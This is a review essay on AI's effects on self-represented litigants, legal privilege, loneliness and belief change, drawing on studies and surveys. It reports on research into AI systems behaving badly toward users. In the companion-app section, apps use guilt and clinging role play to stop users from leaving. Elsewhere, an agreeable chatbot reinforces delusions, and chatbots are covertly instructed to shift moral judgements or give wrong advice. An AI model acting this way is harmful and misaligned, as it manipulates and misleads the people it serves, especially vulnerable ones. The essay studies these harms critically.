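State courts, and AI use in them, are harder to study. Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. They excluded debt collection cases (KQED, *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, 2026). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, however, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their estimate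 with filings from Charlotin's database, where they could be confident that someone had used AI.

Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of a sample of federal complaints from early 2026 as written with AI help. Georgetown Law objects that nobody had tested the detector on legal writing. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms seem rare, but it may miss many documents that AI helped to write.

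Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined whether the lawsuits are any better. He scored federal complaints by people without lawyers on three features of AI prose: even sentence length, varied vocabulary and words that models overuse. He then compared the high-scoring complaints with the rest, leaving out any on standard court forms.

| | Resembles AI writing | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
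| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be chance, because only 47 of the AI-like cases reached a clear judgment and about three of those plaintiffs won. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but it doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case. People whose claims are too weak to interest a lawyer may be the most likely to use a chatbot. The comparison also covers only finished cases. AI-like complaints became more common over time, so they are newer on average, and the finished ones will include more quick dismissals. Shah and Levy, who compared all cases over the same 180-day period, found little change in how cases without lawyers ended. There is therefore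 better evidence that AI has failed to improve people's chances than that it has worsened them.

Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to a remedy. If filings nearly double and the win rate stays the same, more people win, and some who lose may still value having been heard. But the extra plaintiffs are not mainly the poor people optimists hope to reach. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got the filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it is still "very, very, very rare" for someone without a lawyer to win.

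Judges have noticed both better and worse filings. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, sees both invented cases and better-drafted claims, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge, wrote that AI holds "great promise" for access to justice, TechSpot reports. In October, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

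Courts are under pressure, though judges can't always tell where it comes from. By mid-2025, cases without lawyers were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. American cases were not yet taking longer to finish, but every motion or response takes up somebody's time, and extra motions that are easy to produce could eventually delay everyone else in the queue. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases involving people who represented themselves in 2025–26, up from 477 the year before, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the rise to AI.

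### Confidentiality

A client can usually tell a lawyer damaging facts without the other side finding out, because attorney-client privilege protects confidential conversations about legal advice. The work product doctrine also protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Conversations with a chatbot may have neither protection.

Bradley Heppner, a defendant in an American fraud case, used the public version of Claude to analyse his situation after he received a grand jury subpoena. He later shared the resulting documents with his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 of the documents when it searched his home, and prosecutors wanted to read them. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that they could. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), neither he nor the parties had found an earlier case on the question.

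Claude is not a lawyer, so the conversations were not between a client and a lawyer. The work product argument failed because Heppner had not acted at his lawyers' direction. According to another firm, Ogletree Deakins, Rakoff also found that the information was no longer confidential once Heppner gave it to an outside AI company.

The ruling does not mean that every use of AI removes privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that Rakoff applied ordinary privilege rules, and that the result might have differed if a lawyer had told the client to use the tool. Other judges do not have to follow Rakoff, and in *Warner v. Gilbarco* another court reached the opposite conclusion at about the same time, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed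 and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator to talk to his lawyer would also lose privilege. They fear the ruling threatens the access to legal help that AI can provide.

A tenant without a lawyer will get better advice if he tells the chatbot that he stopped paying rent before the boiler broke, but this may also create a record that his landlord's lawyer can ask to see. If he leaves it out, the chatbot may recommend a defence that fails in court. Few people are likely to think about this trade-off when they are frightened of losing their home.

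### How to find out whether AI helps

A Georgetown Law critic argues there is little evidence that legal technology helps people. The court records do not settle this, because they show who filed and how the case ended, but not what would have happened to the same person without AI. They also omit people who settled early, moved out or sensibly decided not to sue.

A randomised trial could follow tenants who have just received a court summons. One group would get a current AI adviser, another the court's usual self-help material, and a third a short call with a legal aid lawyer. Researchers would check court records for who answered the summons on time and who lost, then ask the tenants a year later whether they had kept their home and how much they owed. A good settlement would count as a success. With the tenants' consent, and legal protection for the transcripts, researchers could also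 read the conversations to see whether the decisive fact never came up or the tenant ignored sound advice.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If 40% of tenants normally answered on time, the trial would need nearly 400 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 50%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 47% in the share who lose their home would take more than 4,000 per group. Many people in the comparison group would use a chatbot anyway. If 40% of them did, compared with 90% of those given the AI adviser, the measured effect would be about half the true one, so the trial would need four times as many people.

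Even a trial of that size would not show what happens when almost every tenant in a city uses the same adviser. Landlords' lawyers might prepare more carefully, or judges might grow impatient with defences they kept seeing. Researchers would have to introduce the adviser at randomly chosen courthouses and compare results across whole courts to measure these effects.

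## Do AI companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Researchers have to measure loneliness by asking people how they feel, and the answers depend on when they ask. People usually feel less lonely just after talking to an AI companion. Over weeks the results are mixed, and the clearest gains come from apps built for mental health. Heavy users tend to be lonelier than light users, but that does not show that the chatbot made them lonely.

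### How a chatbot becomes a companion

Some AI products are sold as companions. Users of Character.AI talk to fictional people, celebrities or characters they create themselves, while Replika offers each user a single companion. But most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose system and only 5% had used a dedicated companion.

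Many people who use chatbots for emotional support probably never set out to find a companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute the common picture of lonely users deliberately seeking comfort from companion apps. NPR interviewed a 15-year-old in Texas who uses chatbots to practise test questions (OPB, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Before a chemistry test that frightened him, he also kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?"

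Several features make it easy to grow attached to a chatbot. It is available at any hour, for as long as the user wants to talk. With memory switched on, it can ask about a job interview the user mentioned earlier. It is warm and tends to agree, and its personality stays much the same from day to day, so users come to feel they know it. When Replika removed erotic role play, some users reported something like grief.

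A chatbot's warmth seems to matter more than its memory. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,381 people to talk for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points out of 100 with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant. It did not change significantly with a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion. People who had the caring version felt much more "heard", which statistically accounted for most of the difference. Kirk's team randomly gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to how attached they became. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm one thought it remembered them better.

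### How many young people have one

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% used AI as a companion and 68% asked it for advice. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion had human friends too. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

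Estimates of use vary widely with the question asked. The American advocacy group Common Sense Media found that nearly three in four teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once (*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 2025). In its 2026 data, which OPB reported in October, nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. In a survey of 5,500 pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, nearly two thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or support when they were stressed, lonely or anxious.

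Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report that 39% of American adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, yet 49% of them chose "hurt" and 23% "help". Asian Americans were the only ethnic group in which more people chose "help" (37%) than "hurt" (25%).

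### Why lonely users confuse the surveys

In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. This gap could appear even if AI companions had no effect on loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to try them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that three in five of the lonely ones try a companion, compared with one in four of the others. If the companion has no effect, 120 of the 320 users (38%) will be lonely, compared with 80 of the 680 non-users (12%).

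| | Use a companion | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 120 | 80 |
| Not lonely | 200 | 600 |
| Share who are lonely | 37.5% | 11.8% |

If lonely people are more likely to take up AI companions, users could be three times as likely to be lonely as non-users even if the companions had no effect. If the companions ended loneliness for one in ten of their lonely users, the share of users who are lonely would fall only to about 34% in this example, and a survey would still make companions look harmful. Gallup's researchers therefore say their data cannot show whether loneliness or companion use came first.

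In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, described in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, only 12% said they had started using the apps to cope with loneliness, though people may be reluctant to admit that they are lonely.

Surveying the same people twice helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but something else may cause both. A man whose marriage is breaking up, for example, may grow lonelier and also talk to a chatbot more. Randomly assigning who uses a chatbot deals with both problems.

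### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence for short-term relief is causal. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger online, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. The table shows average loneliness out of 100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
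| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion did about as well as the stranger. The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people in each, and started from quite different levels. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for failing one confusing question, but report that the results held when they included those people.

A longer experiment tested whether the relief continued. For a week, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered questions about their loneliness. Each conversation lowered loneliness by about six points on average. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but at least as fast in the group without a chatbot, perhaps because the daily questions felt like someone checking in. The experiment therefore shows that companions can relieve loneliness repeatedly, but provides little evidence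 that the relief builds up.

Doing nothing for 15 minutes and talking to a stranger on a paid survey website are both weak comparisons for an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

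### Chatbots as treatment

The case for benefit is stronger when the chatbot is designed to treat an illness. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built on established methods of psychotherapy. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and access for four more, and the rest went on a waiting list.

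Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages compare the same people before and after using the chatbot, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. But all three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list, and because participants were randomly assigned, that difference is good evidence that the chatbot caused some of the improvement.

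Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the therapy and how much from having something attentive to talk to. People used Therabot for about six hours in all, often in the middle of the night, and felt a bond with it similar to the one patients report with human therapists. Nearly three quarters were having no other treatment, so the optimists' comparison of AI with no help at all fits this trial well.

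A larger trial randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of conversational AI, weekly group therapy with psychologists, or a waiting list, according to ReachMD. The AI reduced anxiety but not symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The investigators, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, thought it was best used as early help or alongside other care.

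An app for people who are not ill has also reduced loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a six-week randomised trial with 486 students, those given a wellness companion called Flourish became less lonely than those without it. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish. Both also worked on a newer randomised trial, on stress, depression and anxiety, which Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository* lists as a Harvard Business School working paper from October 2026. Trials by independent teams would carry more weight because those teams have more reason to look for failures.

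### A month with a general-purpose chatbot

General-purpose chatbots have a weaker record. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

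In the finding that made headlines, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the analysis adjusted for their starting levels. This does not show that longer use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may talk for longer.

On average, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the four weeks. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the season could explain either change. The comparisons between voice and text are closer to causal evidence. After adjusting for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But voice also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for a factor the experiment itself changed can distort the result.

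Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth directly. They isolated a pattern of activity in Llama 3.1, an open model, that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and confiding in the user. They could turn this pattern up or down. They randomly assigned each of their 2,028 participants to one of five settings and asked them to chat with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

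In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But users of the warmer versions also showed more attachment, feeling sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction, though far milder here.

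About 23% of participants showed that pattern. Warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones, and one for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional subjects. These are causal estimates, but the pattern is a description of trends in people's ratings over a month, not a diagnosis.

Compared with colder chatbots, the warmer versions had no measurable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a benefit larger than about 0.1 standard deviations (SD). This comparison does not show that chatbots in general are useless. People who talked about personal problems ended up slightly worse off (by 0.06 SD) than those who debated politics, but no worse off than those who had chatted only once. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm.

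Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, halfway between neutral and the maximum. The typical commercial model released in 2025 was just over a quarter of the way up. Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, when warmth is most appealing, so they may overestimate how much users will like it later.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion companies earn more when users stay, and some of their products try to stop users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a human user on six popular apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. The tactics included guilt ("You're leaving already?"), hints of something worth staying for, and role play in which the companion grabs the user's arm.

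| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish. With it, the average is 31%. The range matters more, since it shows that a company can build a companion that simply lets people go. (De Freitas has also worked with Flourish's staff on trials of their app.)

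The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Having the companion say that it wanted to tell them one more thing caused them to stay for 98 seconds and send 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages, and three quarters of those who replied to a manipulative farewell repeated that they were leaving. The added time was short, and the experiment did not measure loneliness. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so using them may not be profitable.

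### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also test AI's effects by taking it away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for one day or two weeks. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

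The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change measurably.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot that helps with such things may therefore remove small occasions for contact even when nobody treats it as a friend. Studies of companion apps would miss this effect.

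The result is causal but tentative. Participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Two weeks later, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 SD, although their logged ChatGPT use no longer clearly differed. New habits of seeing people could explain the difference in loneliness, but so could the loss of nearly a third of the original sample by then.

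*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for longer, an average of 12 months. People who used it heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and those using it heavily at the end saw fewer people in person and had lower well-being. This fits the idea that companions displace human contact, but the study was observational. It measured final chatbot use, contact and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which changed first, and only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey. The link was also weak. Fairly heavy use (one standard deviation above average) was associated, through reduced contact, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

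### A good evening and a worse year

The short experiments and the year-long study can both be right. Imagine a man whose loneliness score is 35 in January. He talks to a companion every evening, which lowers his score by six points until he goes to bed. Feeling less need for company, he stops going for a drink with colleagues on Thursdays, and by December two friendships have lapsed and his usual score has risen to 40. A researcher who measures his loneliness before and after a conversation that month will record a fall from 40 to 34 and correctly conclude that the conversation helped. But he is lonelier for most of the day than he was in January, which gives him more reason to open the app.

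The numbers are invented, and the year could have the opposite result. A shy student might rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot, then have it with her flatmate and gain a friend. The effect depends on whether the companion fills time when nobody else was available or replaces someone who was. A widower who talks to Replika at three in the morning loses no human company, but a teenager who talks to it through lunch might. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told OPB that preliminary data suggest that unhappy children turn to AI and that it may make some of them unhappier.

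Average effects also seem to be small in both directions. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used survey data from American adults to imitate a randomised trial. It found that people who used generative AI did not go on to have more depressive symptoms than similar people who did not use it. The researchers say they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable users.

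### Suicidal thoughts

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. If the share has not changed, the number would now be about 1.8 million because ChatGPT has more users.

The figure counts people who showed signs of crisis, and most of them may have been in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. It does not measure whether the replies helped. The signs are also so rare that even a small error rate would distort the figure. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those errors would make up two thirds of the total.

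In the more recent JED survey, pupils who turned to AI in emotional distress were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts or attempts. JED's head of research, Kayla Anderson, said it was unclear whether AI contributed to their distress or distressed pupils were more likely to use it. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

The Therabot trial suggests that safe use may require a lot of supervision. The app showed users in danger a button for the emergency services or a crisis line, and researchers were ready to step in. They intervened 15 times among 106 users over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. People who confide in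 a general-purpose chatbot at home usually have no clinician watching.

### Conversations that strengthen delusions

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, but the worry is that a chatbot can strengthen a false belief.

Suppose a woman suspects that her neighbours are signalling to each other with their lights. She asks a chatbot whether the pattern could mean something, and it suggests a few possibilities. The chatbot then draws on those guesses in its next reply, and if it has memory, the theory can carry over to the next day. A friend might grow worried or bored by the third evening, or ring her sister, but a chatbot that tends to agree may keep helping her look for patterns. She may also talk to it more because her friends have stopped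 listening.

The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found that this does happen. Some replies, for example, confirmed users' beliefs that they were being stalked. Conversation logs show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the user would have recovered sooner without it. The evidence consists mainly of such logs and case reports because trials of ordinary users are too small to detect rare harms, and researchers cannot ethically assign people with delusions to a chatbot that encourages them.

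## Do conversations with AI change beliefs, and do people notice bad advice?

Researchers can run trials on beliefs more common than delusions, such as a conspiracy theory or an opinion on housing policy. Models instructed to change such beliefs reliably do so, but political opinions mostly return to what they were within months. People are poor at noticing when a model is wrong, unless they learn the right answer soon afterwards.

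### Conspiracy theories

A short conversation with AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand first reported this effect in 2024 and found that it lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why it happens. Researchers had often assumed that evidence could do little against conspiracy theories, because believers hold them for other reasons, such as distrust of officials or loyalty to a group. Across nine trials, belief fell by an average of 0.45 SD, according to a review that Velez and colleagues cite.

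In these experiments, a participant describes a theory they believe and the evidence for it, and a model summarises this in one statement. The participant rates from 0 to 100 how confident they are that the statement is true, before and after the AI argues against it. The new experiments involved 2,193 American adults. In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the procedure at a time.

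| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

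Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard one. It still called the theory false, but relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so other features, such as the AI's apparent neutrality, may have contributed a little.

In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 points after a single message tailored to the participant, and 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. The AI also persuaded people with little trust in AI, though somewhat less. Most participants still believed their theory, but 23% of those who had thought it more likely true than false thought it more likely false after the full conversation.

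These results support the sceptics' claim that people respond to reasons. But the AI argued against theories that the evidence mostly contradicts, so the experiments could not show whether people would resist equally fluent arguments for something false.

### Political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments on politics. They instructed 19 models to argue for set positions on 707 issues in conversations of about nine minutes, and 76,977 UK adults took part. Compared with a control group, people moved 8.3 points out of 100 towards the model's position when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when they told it to supply facts and evidence.

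Personal information about the user added only 0.4 points on average, which is evidence against the fear that AI persuades mainly by tailoring its arguments to each person. Model size mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, so a company's later training choices can matter more than size.

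The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a user's mind most, and had it choose from at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of the older GPT-4o, so developers without the largest models can also build persuasive AI.

Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each extra factual claim. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

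AI now persuades people better than experts do in written conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with 19 professional canvassers. AI moved opinions by about 14 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research.

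The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply.

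A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* compared 15 combinations of models and conversation styles, and found that the combinations that changed opinions more did not change behaviour more. In a second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition.

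Information can still affect behaviour when it is about the action itself. In the comparison with professional canvassers, Claude Opus 4.6 told people what donations to Save the Children achieve. Compared with a control group, these people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus, while people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

### A neutral question about history

The experiment closest to ordinary use is by Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They asked GPT-4o for factual summaries, without asking it to persuade anyone, of two events: the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The 1,912 American participants read these summaries, Wikipedia's, or versions that GPT-4o had written with a deliberate liberal or conservative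 slant. All the summaries were accurate.

Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, neutral request | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |

The difference between Wikipedia and the neutral request was 0.14 SD, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. This overstates the change, because both averages lie about halfway between those two labels. The neutral request had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately.

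The comparison shows that two accurate accounts of the same event can leave readers with slightly different opinions because they emphasise different things. Checking the facts would not reveal this kind of influence. The comparison cannot show that Wikipedia is the unbiased source.

Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, had half expected to find no effect. He thinks one appeared because few people know about these events, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably not have changed opinions (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). Participants read a text instead of chatting with an AI, and gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

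Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, but the study did not test this. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers some support, as it found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased. However, the effect of covert persuasion did not clearly build up in Velez and colleagues' study.

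### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the original one.

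A small study suggests that moral judgements may be slower to change back. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For four other acts, they chatted about neutral matters instead. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5, and for severity if it was below 5.

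When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for severity, which it did with only 26 participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Opinions on how harshly to punish people changed much less consistently.

Teng and colleagues suggest that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the evidence for this is weak. Neither of the changes after the day of the conversation was statistically significant. In the larger comparison, of 47 people, the leniency ratings fell by another 0.17 points, and so did the ratings in the neutral condition.

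The design raises another doubt, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. In the neutral condition, averaging high and low ratings together would hide this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation, but comparing acts with similar first ratings in a larger sample would be more convincing.

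The researchers also conclude that participants did not notice the manipulation, because participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can find someone convincing while knowing that person is arguing a case. The study also tested what happens when a chatbot is instructed to persuade, so it does not show that people's morals change when they ask an ordinary chatbot about a dispute at work.

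AI can also encourage people to hold their beliefs less rigidly. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a reflective conversation raised intellectual humility (roughly, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong) by 0.41 SD, and the effect was the same size after 14 days. Two weeks is too short to tell whether this change, or the one in moral judgements, would outlast the changes in political opinion.

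### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Someone who cannot judge an answer may still learn whether to trust the adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half the size it will have on day 10. (The answer is day 9, and the wrong option was day 5.)

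The procedure then had three steps:

1. Participants discussed four of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for particular answers, so that it was always right, right half the time or never right.
2. In some groups, the screen showed the correct answer after each conversation. The other groups got no feedback.
3. In a fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

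The first two experiments, with 251 students, used a fifth question that participants were unsure about. The third, with 420 students, used one they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the people who talked with GPT-4.5 ended up agreeing with it.

| Fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
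|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When participants got no feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to whether they followed its advice. An adviser that had been wrong every time still talked 48% of participants out of a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Participants often resisted individual wrong answers in the earlier conversations, but this did not make them less likely to follow the adviser later.

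Feedback helped people calibrate their trust, but it did not make them safe from bad advice. When they were unsure, 61% followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times, even though that group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They also could not tell whether its bad advice came from error or from instructions to mislead them.

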